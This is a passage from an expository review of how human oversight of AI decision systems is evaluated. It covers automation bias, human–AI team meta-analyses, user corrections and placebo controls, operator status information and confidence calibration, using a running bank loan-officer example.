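Suppose reviewer A had judged the ten files with wrong recommendations before seeing the advice, and got eight right. After seeing it, A kept six of those eight decisions, so A's relative self-reliance is $6/8 = 0.75$. The advice caused two of A's four misses, and A would have made the other two without it. A's error rate on these files rose from 20% to 40%, and this 20-point rise measures the effect of automation bias. A warning about trusting the system too much might help with the two misses the advice caused, but probably not with the others.

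Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to correct advice in 30% of the cases where their own answer was wrong, and kept their correct answer in 72% of the cases where the advice was wrong. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants switched to correct advice in 39% of cases, an increase on the edge of statistical significance, and kept their correct answers about as often as before. Participants tended to ignore good advice more than they accepted bad advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

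This method takes time because each reviewer must work through each file unaided before seeing the recommendation. Doing so may also make reviewers think more carefully than they normally do on the job, so a bank's officers could perform better in the test than they do on real applications.

### Does human review improve outcomes?

In the best-known critique of oversight policies, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people can't perform the functions these policies assign to them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a reviewer's presence makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies shirk responsibility for it. Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce empirical evidence that the proposed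 human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process.

The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Results varied enormously between experiments. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the average loss relative to the better of the two disappears among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues have since built *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, and it still shows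 the same overall pattern as the 2024 paper.

Splitting the results by who was better at the task is more useful to an evaluator than these averages. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and pool of participants, and an equally accurate AI, on different tasks.

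| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for overruling a system that could tell them apart.

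This evidence counts less against oversight than it appears to, because accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Reviewer A would count as a failure in such an experiment because A turned 10 mistakes into 13, but A would be worth having if wrongful refusals were twice as harmful as needless overrides. Gaube and colleagues include the severity of harm in their definition of effectiveness, and the meta-analysis can't show whether reviewers caught the worst errors.

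Human oversight is supposed to prevent discrimination, among other harms, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 528 people in Italy and Germany first added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" AI, which didn't. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. Some decided alone and others had advice from one of the AIs. The researchers told those who had advice which AI it came from, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

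The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to disregard advice from algorithms, and not automation bias.

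Comparing the groups complicates that conclusion. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italian applicants. So the professionals absorbed some of the AI's bias even though they rejected much of its advice. An auditor who looked only at how often they went against the AI would have concluded that they were judging independently.

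### Poor overseers or poor arrangements?

Defenders of oversight reply that these studies show problems with poor arrangements more than with oversight itself. Vaccaro and colleagues take a similar view of their own results, arguing that researchers should look for better ways of combining people and AI, not give up on it. In over 95% of the human–AI systems they analysed, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the AI and the person in advance.

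Conditions at work may be worse than in the laboratory. Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the *Financial Times* that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (Ford School, 2025). In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals' pay depended on picking applicants who performed well, and nothing rewarded them for being fair. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well, and put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. These conditions may help explain why their oversight failed to prevent discrimination.

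Oversight also works in some places. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers mention child welfare experts who corrected erroneous advice from an algorithm. People can also contribute without checking the AI. A study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, found that combining human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either alone, because people and AI systems make different kinds of errors. This is good evidence that people have something to add, but not that human review works, because pooling diagnoses doesn't require anyone to work out which of the AI's answers to reject.

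The reply is harder to defend for the improvements that people have already tried. Explanations and confidence levels are the standard ways to help a reviewer, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. The three experiments that divided the task showed a gain, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been a loss. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers another remedy. It argues that the experiments in the meta-analysis neglected human learning, including what people could learn from seeing how their decisions turned out, and therefore underestimate what a person and an AI could achieve together. That is plausible, but the researchers in The Parliament Magazine also report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations,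 even after an explanation of how it worked.

The comparison between birds and hotel reviews is even harder to explain away, because the arrangement was the same and the outcomes were opposite. Something other than the arrangement made the difference, most likely the participants' own skill. If giving people a task they are bad at counts as a poor arrangement, that rules out reviewers wherever the system is clearly better than they are and they have no separate information. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the irony that developers often build an AI system to improve on human experts, and those same experts end up overseeing it. The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used systems much weaker than today's, so this situation is probably more common now.

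The reply could also become impossible to refute, since one can blame any failure on the arrangement after the fact. Langer, Lazar and Baum have a similar worry about audits, where a deployer could defend almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible option. The reply is useful only if its defenders specify the better arrangement in advance and test it. A bank that blames missed errors on hurried officers could give them twice as long for each file, plant a new set of errors that are equally hard to spot, and see whether $d'$ rises.

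## How do users judge the control they have and the effect of their corrections?

Drills and planted errors record what users do, but asking users about their control is much easier. Researchers usually use a questionnaire to measure *perceived control*, the amount of control users say they have. A bank that can't spare its loan officers for a drill could still have them rate a few statements about the system at the end of a shift. Their answers may be wrong, though, because officers can feel in charge of a system that doesn't respond to their corrections, or powerless over one that applies every correction they make.

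### Asking users whether they feel in control

A typical questionnaire item about control comes from *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a study of SpotMe, an assistant that offers unrequested help to people exploring a data dashboard. Participants rated the statement "I felt in control of how SpotMe participated during my dashboard exploration" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement is about when and how the assistant joins in, so someone who can silence it at will could reasonably answer 7 even if they have no way to correct its output.

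Surveys need separate questions about corrections. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked people who had been correcting a system how much they agreed that "The system correctly uses the information I enter". This measures whether users think their corrections have an effect. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability*, asked how important it would be to be able to give a system feedback, which measures a wish for control, and how well the system would sort another set of emails, which measures an expectation of improvement. Averaging the answers to all these questions would give a meaningless score, because a loan officer, for example, might want control badly because they have so little of it.

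Questions about control can give unclear results if they are too broad. *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact* (2023) compared versions of an e-learning platform for adolescents, some of which let pupils steer the recommendations. Pupils who had this control reported no greater sense of control than pupils who didn't, although they were well aware of it and often used it. Their answers to the control questions fell towards the two ends of the scale, and the researchers suspect that pupils interpreted the questions differently. Some may have thought about choosing an exercise, and others about whether they had to do maths at all. Pupils with the control did score higher on questions about revising their preferences, but the difference was only marginally significant.

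An assessor can reduce this problem by asking about one action at a time. "I could change the income figure the system used" leaves a loan officer much less room for interpretation than "I felt in control". Recording how often officers use each control also helps. The researchers on the e-learning study had several reasons to doubt their null result, including pupils' frequent use of the control.

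Psychologists also have an indirect measure of the *sense of agency*, the feeling of having caused something. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the two events to be closer together than they were. In a typical test, participants watch a fast clock hand and report where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. Patrick Haggard and colleagues described this effect, known as *intentional binding*, in 2002. When they used magnetic stimulation of the brain to make a participant's finger twitch, the gap before the tone seemed longer. A researcher could compare the size of the effect when a person triggers an action and when an automated system does.

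Participants aren't asked about control, so they have less opportunity to give the answer they think the researcher wants. But the method only works for gaps of around a second or less, so a bank can't use it to study a correction that takes effect next month. People also perceive events as closer together when they believe one caused the other, so the effect may partly reflect beliefs about causes rather than a feeling of agency. The method also measures only the experience of control, so a button that does nothing could produce the effect as long as a tone reliably follows each press.

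### How a correction takes effect

Whether users correctly judge the effect of their corrections depends on what the system does with those corrections. The simplest kind of correction is *relabelling*. For example, a loan officer marks a refusal as wrong, the bank stores the file with the label "approve", and the model changes when someone next retrains it. Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, point out that retraining can be costly and that users may have to label many cases before they see any difference. The label also leaves out the reason for the correction. If the officer changed the decision because the system had misread the applicant's income, the model may instead learn that people with this applicant's job are good borrowers.

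A user can supply the reason by correcting an explanation. The system shows which features of an application led to its decision, and the officer marks one of them as irrelevant. One method then makes copies of the application that differ only in that feature and adds them to the training data with the same label, so the model learns to ignore that feature. Other methods instead penalise the model during training for relying on the feature. All these methods still require retraining. Teso and colleagues warn that they also depend on the explanation accurately showing how the model decides. If it doesn't, the officer may be correcting a flaw in the explanation rather than in the model.

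Users can also write rules, or describe what they want to a language model in plain words. Wang et al. (2024) compare both approaches with labelling as ways for people to build and revise their own content filters.

Rules can work immediately. Daly and colleagues built a *rule overlay*, a layer on top of a trained model that applies users' rules without retraining it. Their example is a bank that approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree, and then lowers the age limit to 26. The model learned from decisions made under the old policy, so it may go on refusing people aged 27 to 30. The overlay shows a bank officer the old rule as an explanation of the model's approvals. The officer changes 30 to 26, and the overlay stores both versions.

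Suppose the next applicant is 28, earns 60,000 and has a master's degree.

1. The model assesses the application and refuses it.
2. The overlay finds that the applicant satisfies the new rule but not the old one, and that the new rule would approve the loan.
3. It makes a temporary copy of the application and changes the age to 31, just past the old limit. Everything else stays the same.
4. It runs the model on the copy. If the model approves, the overlay approves the real applicant, and reports the officer's rule and the change it made to the age.

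The point of the copy is to find out whether age was the obstacle. A simple filter that approved everyone who met the new rule couldn't distinguish an applicant whom the model refused for being 28 from one whom it refused for missing repayments. Written formally, with $e$ for the old rule, $e'$ for the new one and $t$ for the function that alters the copy, the alteration has to satisfy

$$e'(x) = 1 \iff e(t(x)) = 1$$

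for every applicant $x$. An applicant meets the new rule exactly when the altered copy meets the old one.

If the model refuses the copy too, the overlay keeps that refusal under a *soft constraint*. Under a *hard constraint*, it follows the officer's rule and approves the loan. The bank's choice between them largely determines how much control the officer has, because under a soft constraint the model's refusal can still override the rule. Daly and colleagues suggest hard constraints for cases such as regulatory compliance.

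The soft version can also fail when the officer is right, because the overlay treats the old rule as exact when it only approximates how the model decides. If the model actually starts approving people at 33, it will reject the copy aged 31 even though age was the only obstacle, and the officer will see no result from a correct change.

The overlay's side effects are easier to predict than those of retraining. A 28-year-old who earns 40,000 meets neither rule, so this correction does not change the model's decision. The effects are harder to predict when rules conflict, for example if one officer relaxes the age limit while another tightens the income requirement for young applicants. Daly and colleagues kept their rules free of conflicts and note that with conflicting rules, a user would need to see which other rules a change affects. They designed the overlay to keep users' rules after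 the bank retrains the model, even if the new model no longer produces the explanation that the user edited.

Their tests simulated the user with a program that had learned its rules from an entire dataset and corrected models trained on only some of the data. On four public datasets, the soft overlay mostly improved accuracy between retrainings. In another test, the model started with 2% of the data. Hard rules quickly did better than retraining on newly labelled cases in batches of ten, while soft rules fell behind because they still relied on a model trained on very little data. These results probably overstate how well the method works, since the simulated user always had a good rule to offer. Teso and colleagues add that an overlay works as a "band-aid", and that results get worse once the behaviour users want is too far from what the model learned.

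### What "perceived feedback quality" measured

Guo and colleagues (2022), whose study supplied two of McCormack and Bendechache's criteria, also used rules. According to Teso and colleagues, their system was a Tic-Tac-Toe program whose explanations were rules from the same kind of explainer that Daly and colleagues used. The researchers tried two ways of correcting it, one visual and one in which participants could create, edit or remove rules. Participants who could interact with the system in this way were more satisfied with it.

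Satisfaction differs from control, and Teso and colleagues' summary doesn't include the questionnaire, so it is unclear exactly what "perceived feedback quality" means. The study's design suggests that it referred to corrections, since giving them was participants' main task, but the program also gave participants explanations, and the phrase may have referred to those.

Even if the phrase did refer to corrections, it could mean at least three things: how good users thought their corrections were, how easily they could express them, or how well the system used them. A loan officer could be certain that a correction was right, struggle to enter it, and have no idea what the system did with it. An assessor using the criterion would do better to write a separate statement for each meaning, such as "I could tell the system what was wrong with its decision" and "After I corrected the system, it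 stopped making that mistake".

### Does correcting a system lower trust in it?

In a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who could correct an AI system trusted it less than people who could not. The researchers had expected the opposite, at least for a system that improved in response. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 images in which an AI system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had actually prepared the boxes by hand and put errors in 18 of the 90 images. All participants said whether each image was right or wrong. In half of the conditions, they also fixed the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and were told that the system would use their corrections to update itself between rounds. A 45-second pause made this more believable, but the corrections had no effect. The researchers had set in advance whether the accuracy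 would rise from 70% to 90%, stay at 80% or fall from 90% to 70%.

People who made corrections trusted the system less, as measured by their agreement with statements such as "The system performs reliably" ($F(1,147) = 7.61$, $p < 0.01$). The $F$ statistic compares the differences between groups with the differences within them, and the $p$ value means that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The effect was fairly small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust, and didn't depend on whether the system got better or worse. Honeycutt and colleagues think that people who make corrections remember the errors better because fixing an error takes more time and effort than noticing it.

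The experiment changed two things at once, because only the people who made corrections believed the system was learning. A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), varied them separately. Experiment 1 used the face images again, with accuracy held at 80%. Some participants corrected the boxes and others only marked them right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told some participants that the system was learning and others that it wasn't.

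Experiments 2 and 3 replaced the images with passages from history and computer science textbooks. The system classified each passage and listed the five words that had most influenced its choice. Some participants gave no feedback, others corrected the classification and rated the words, and a third group did the same and also chose a better list of words. The system was again right 80% of the time and did not learn from the feedback.

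| Experiment | Participants | Effect of making corrections on trust | Effect on estimated accuracy | Trend that participants perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower, $F(1,147) = 7.61$, $p < 0.01$ | Lower, $F(1,147) = 6.99$, $p < 0.01$ | Real accuracy differed between groups |
| Faces, 2026 (Experiment 1) | 107 | None significant | Not significant, $F(1,103) = 3.71$, $p = 0.050$ | Worse by the third round |
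| Textbooks, 2026 (Experiment 2) | 144 | None significant, $F(2,141) = 0.846$, $p = 0.431$ | None significant, $F(2,137) = 0.951$, $p = 0.389$ | Better in every round |
| Textbooks, 2026 (Experiment 3) | 94 | None significant, $F(2,101) = 1.509$, $p = 0.226$ | None significant, $F(2,91) = 0.871$, $p = 0.422$ | Better by the third round |

In Honeycutt and colleagues' Experiment 1, the only significant difference was that people who fixed boxes answered more negatively when asked at the end how the system had changed over the three rounds ($F(1,103) = 3.95$, $p < 0.05$). The tests don't support the claim in the introduction to the 2026 paper that fixing the boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to any of the measures.

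The 2020 result could still be right. Experiment 1 had fewer participants, so it could easily have missed an effect this small. It also wasn't an independent test, because Honeycutt and colleagues reused their 2020 data for two of its four groups. But the evidence that making corrections lowers trust now comes mainly from one experiment with one task.

The last column of the table is probably more important for an assessor. Accuracy stayed at 80% throughout the 2026 experiments, yet people thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better. Even participants who gave no feedback on the text thought the classifier was improving, so making corrections can't have been the cause. The fixed order of passages in Experiment 2 might have explained this, but people still perceived an improvement when the researchers varied the order in Experiment 3. Users' reports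 that a system has improved since they started correcting it are therefore weak evidence that it has.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how objective the tasks were. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so correcting a box feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes. Choosing the best five words for identifying a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so it feels more like teaching the system to think as you do. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity by itself. Users also saw reasons for the text classifier's decisions but not for the face detector's.

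The experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this explanation. People reviewed a system that sorted emails into hockey and baseball, a task with a right answer. When the system was about 76% accurate, being able to give feedback made people trust it more and feel less frustrated. People especially disliked seeing explanations they couldn't respond to. When the system was about 95% accurate, people were less frustrated overall, but asking them which words mattered without showing them an explanation reduced their trust.

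The two research groups' weaker systems were about equally accurate, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The amount of work might, since redrawing boxes is more tedious than picking a sport. Expectations may matter too. Smith-Renner and colleagues reminded people with each email that the system wouldn't use their feedback until later, so nobody had reason to be disappointed when the next email showed no improvement.

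Trust is a poor proxy for perceived control. A loan officer might trust a system less after correcting it because the corrections revealed how often it was wrong, which could be good. Lower trust becomes a problem if the officer underestimates the system and starts overriding sound recommendations. A test with planted errors would show this as a higher false alarm rate.

### Controls that do nothing

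The corrections in these experiments were *placebo controls*, which looked real but changed nothing while people were using the systems. Many participants seem to have believed they worked. In Experiment 1 of the 2026 paper, participants who had heard that the system was learning rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7 on average, slightly above the midpoint.

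In the 2020 experiment, people rated uptake higher when accuracy rose than when it stayed the same, by about 0.7 standard deviations. They were crediting their corrections with an improvement that the researchers had scheduled. Yet the people who saw accuracy fall didn't rate uptake significantly lower than either of the other groups. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that this was because people in that group had made the most corrections in the final round, just before the questionnaire. So if a bank's officers report that their corrections work, the reason could be that the provider has released a better model, or just that the officers have made a lot of corrections recently.

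A placebo control might also change how people use a system. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, asked 181 people to imagine they were team leaders filling a vacancy. For each of three applicants, participants gave a rating, saw a recommendation from a fictional AI system, and then rated the applicant again. One group first set the system's priorities, such as how much weight to give to work experience, but the researchers had written all the recommendations in advance.

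The people with the placebo control moved 30% of the way towards the system's recommendation on average, compared with 6% for people who only received the recommendation. The $p$ value was 0.023, which would normally count as significant, but Zysk and colleagues made four comparisons, so they required a value below 0.0125. Another group, who were told that an experienced colleague had verified the recommendations, moved 33% of the way, and their result met the stricter threshold ($p = 0.011$).

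Zysk and colleagues conclude that verification increased people's use of the advice and that the placebo control had no demonstrated effect. This matches the test results, but the two groups differed from the baseline by almost the same amount (0.27 and 0.24), so the data give no reason to think that only verification works. The experiment is also too small to determine this, and each person saw only three recommendations. In addition, the main test is reported as $F(3,183)$, which would fit 187 participants, not 181.

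Users may like a control that does very little almost as much as one that does a lot. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and that the amount they could modify them by made relatively little difference. A bank whose officers ignore an accurate system might therefore get them to use it by allowing small adjustments. But asking users may be a poor way to assess how much control they have, because people who care so little about the size of a control may not report it accurately.

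Honeycutt and colleagues describe similar behaviour among users of a system that recommends academic papers to cite. Users who could adjust the weights behind the recommendations found the same recommendations more relevant, and tended to accept them immediately after adjusting the weights.

Placebo controls probably stop working once users realize the controls do nothing. Research on human teams, which Honeycutt and colleagues also cite, found that people trust a decision less if someone asks for their input and then ignores it. People who feel that their corrections have no effect can end up more frustrated than if they had no control. The 2020 experiment took about 14 minutes on average, which gave people little chance to notice, but a loan officer who corrects the same misreading of overtime pay every week will eventually notice that the corrections aren't working.

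Designers can create ineffective controls unintentionally. According to Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google's design guide for AI products, a button for seeing more or less of something may only filter what appears on the screen, without affecting the model's future recommendations. Users who expect the model to learn from the button will be confused or frustrated. The guide also warns that each new piece of feedback tends to have less effect than the one before, and that real improvements may be too subtle to notice. Users can therefore mistakenly conclude that a working control has no effect.

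### Measuring what corrections change

An evaluator who wants to know whether corrections work has to look at the system's decisions. The first thing to establish is *uptake*, the share of corrections that the system follows. This needs a comparison, because a system may change for other reasons. The evaluator could keep a second copy of the model and update it in exactly the same way, except without the user's corrections:

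$$\text{net uptake} = \frac{\text{cases decided as the user asked} - \text{same cases decided that way by the uncorrected copy}}{\text{corrections made}}$$

Suppose a loan officer corrects 40 decisions in a month. After the next update, the bank runs the 40 files again, and 30 of the decisions match the officer's corrections. A copy of the model updated without the corrections also matches 10, because the bank retrained both models on new data. The net uptake is $(30 - 10)/40 = 50\%$, but the bank would have reported 75% without the uncorrected copy.

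A model can also memorise the corrected files without learning the rule behind the corrections. To check for this, the evaluator could write a new file for each correction, with the same problem but different details. If the officer corrected the system's treatment of overtime pay for a nurse, the new file could be about a bus driver. Suppose the corrected model gets 14 of the 40 new files right and the uncorrected copy gets 6. Net uptake on new cases is then 20%, and the officer will have to keep correcting most of the same mistakes.

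High uptake isn't always desirable, since users make mistakes too. Teso and colleagues list "always honoring feedback" among the principles for systems that learn from users, because people may stop correcting a system that ignores them. But a bank wouldn't want a system to learn from an officer who is wrong about lending policy. The bank could have a second officer review a sample of corrections, then report uptake separately for the sound and mistaken ones.

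The evaluator should also record how long a correction takes to work and how long it lasts. Google PAIR's guide notes that engineers may have to wait for more data or a new release before they can update a model. If the bank retrains its model every three months, an officer could spend those months overriding a mistake they reported on the first day. The bank can measure how long corrections last by running the same files again after every retraining and whenever the provider replaces the model. A relabelled file might have less influence as the number of newer files grows. A rule in an overlay stays in place, but a soft constraint could give different results with a new model, so the bank would need to test it again too.

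Finally, a correction may change decisions that the user never meant to touch. The evaluator can check for this by running the corrected model and an uncorrected copy on a fixed set of old files unrelated to the corrections, such as 1,000 applications without any overtime pay. Suppose that 15 of the decisions, or 1.5%, differ. If the bank receives 20,000 such applications a year, the officer's 40 corrections would alter about 300 other decisions. Somebody has to read the 15 files to judge whether the changes are improvements. It also matters whether the officer can reverse a correction that turns out badly. Teso and colleagues include easy reversal among their principles, and an evaluator can test it by withdrawing a few corrections and rerunning the files to see whether the earlier decisions return.

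These figures are most useful when compared with the users' ratings. If officers are confident that the system uses their corrections but net uptake is 10%, they may stop looking for mistakes that they think they have already fixed. The bank should tell them that most of their corrections have no lasting effect, and either repair the mechanism or remove it. If net uptake is 90% but officers think their corrections disappear, the mechanism works but they can't see it. Google PAIR's guide contrasts a message that just thanks the user with one from a running app that says the next recommendation "won't include hills". The bank could similarly tell officers which rule has changed, when the change takes effect and which of today's applications it affected.

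## What must a system tell its operator, and how is the quality of that information judged?

A message showing loan officers what their corrections changed is one piece of status information. Officers also need to know whether the rest of the system is working properly, because they have no reason to use even a perfect override unless they know something has gone wrong.

The classic argument for giving operators good feedback comes from aviation. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) blamed accidents on poor feedback, meaning too little information from the machine to the people in charge of it. Many people in the 1980s blamed too much automation instead. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected the plane's pull to the right without alerting the crew, until it reached the limit of what it could correct.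 The plane rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

Norman asks readers to imagine the same flight with a first officer steering by hand. The captain has handed over control in both cases, but the first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more. Norman also describes a 1979 crash that involved no automation, in which the captain became incapacitated during a landing and the first officer didn't realise because this captain rarely answered calls anyway. He concludes that the danger is a lack of feedback, whether from a machine or a person.

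Misleading status information can be as dangerous as none. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a panel light indicated that the power holding a relief valve open had gone off. The operators assumed that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and draining cooling water. The *Three Mile Island incident summary* from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes, because a command to close is not adequate evidence that the valve has closed.

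According to Norman, designers leave feedback out because the automation doesn't need it. A loan system, for example, can refuse applicants just as well when the loan officer can't see why. He also thought the technology of the time couldn't produce a machine that comments on its work as a colleague does, without nagging. Language models can now produce a running commentary on almost anything, so the harder problem today is making sure that the commentary is true and that readers can tell whether it is.

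### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Analyses of what an operator needs to know usually start from *situation awareness*. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

Suppose the bank's system refuses 40 applications overnight, when it normally refuses about 15. To perceive the problem, an officer needs both numbers. To understand it, the officer needs the reasons for the refusals, which might show that the system has started reading overtime pay as zero. The National Academies add that people need to know a system's limitations, how it might err, and how confident it is. To project what will happen next, the officer needs to know that the letters go out at nine and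 that the problem will recur tonight unless someone intervenes.

Each level depends on the ones below it, as IEEE's *Situational Awareness* points out, so an officer who misses the count won't ask about overtime. Endsley's list of typical errors, reproduced in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, distinguishes between data that wasn't available, data that was hard to detect, and data that nobody monitored. The bank could fix the first by adding the count to the screen, and the second by moving it somewhere more prominent. The third may have more to do with the officer's workload.

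Explanations mostly serve the middle level. In the talk *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) contrasted explainability, which often looks back at why a system did something, with transparency, which works in real time and covers much more. The officer could read a detailed justification for all 40 refusals and still not know about the nine o'clock deadline. An evaluator can find such gaps by pausing a simulated shift, hiding the screen, and asking the officer what the system has done, why, and what it will do next.

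### Testing the information itself

Status information should be timely, accurate, and noticeable. It should also disclose any uncertainty, and operators should be able to check it against something other than the system's own reports. Each of these five qualities needs its own test, because a display with only four of them can still mislead.

To test whether information is *timely*, an evaluator can plant a fault in a copy of the system, record when the screen first shows it, and compare the result with the time people need. If officers take 40 minutes to notice a warning, decide and stop the letters, a warning at half past eight is too late. But a quick response from an AI system can also be a harmful interruption, as Chiou and Lee note in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*.

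*Accurate* information matches what happened, including when a command fails. To test this, the evaluator could block the recall of letters, have an officer try to withdraw one, and check whether the screen still shows "withdrawn". If it does, the screen has the same fault as the valve light at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Task II.D*, part of the US nuclear regulator's response to that accident, called for design changes to give a positive indication of valve position.

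Information can be displayed without being noticeable. Norman describes a fuel leak during which the autopilot kept the plane level by slowly turning the control wheel, in full view of the crew. In an informal re-enactment that Norman joined in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel's position despite having read the accident report. An evaluator can plant similar events in ordinary work and record who mentions them without prompting. Norman also gives the overuse of alarms as an example of how not to inform people. If only one alert in fifty needs action, officers will probably learn to dismiss them all.

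Information is *checkable* only if the operator can compare it with a source that doesn't depend on the system, such as the applicant's payslip. To test this, the evaluator can put a false statement on the screen and time how long an officer takes to disprove it with the tools at hand. The system's explanation doesn't count as a second source, because if the system has misread the applicant's income, the explanation will probably repeat the wrong figure and look consistent. This problem is worse when AI agents write the reports on their own work.

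Chiou and Lee argue that control requires the right information at the right time, but that this is not enough, because complex work involves uncertainty and hard choices that no display removes. Too much information can also tire people and tempt them to leave both the decision and the feeling of responsibility for it to the machine. Chiou and Lee want systems to communicate their limits when those limits matter, which is more useful than listing them in the terms of use.

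### Calibration

Honesty about uncertainty is the easiest of these qualities to measure. A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the loan system labels 60 recommendations "90% sure" and 42 of them, or 70%, are right. An officer who believes the label expects 6 mistakes, but there are 18. If the bank sends officers only the recommendations labelled less than 80% sure, nobody will review those 18 mistakes.

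Suppose the system also labels 40 recommendations "60% sure", and 24 of them are right, exactly as the label implies. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving each group weight according to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right| = \frac{60}{100}\,|0.9 - 0.7| + \frac{40}{100}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.12$$

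Here $n_m$ is the number of recommendations in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a system that was underconfident by the same amount would get the same score, although it would waste officers' time instead of hiding errors from them. The measure also needs many cases, because a system that is right 90% of the time will get seven or fewer right out of ten about 7% of the time. The bank can only score recommendations whose right answer it knows, and it can't find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

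Good calibration isn't enough either. In the example, 66 of the 100 recommendations are right, so a system that labelled every one "66% sure" would be perfectly calibrated, but the labels wouldn't help an officer find the 34 mistakes. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, often as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is called the *area under the curve* (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

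A system's internal confidence can be quite reliable without helping its users. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from three now-old language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did worse, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

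The wording of explanations had a large effect on people's confidence in the answers. Explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" lowered it, while longer explanations raised it without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so learning that an answer was doubtful didn't give them a better one. A warning like "not sure" is more useful to an operator who can check the answer, such as a loan officer who can phone an employer.

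### Asking users to rate explanations

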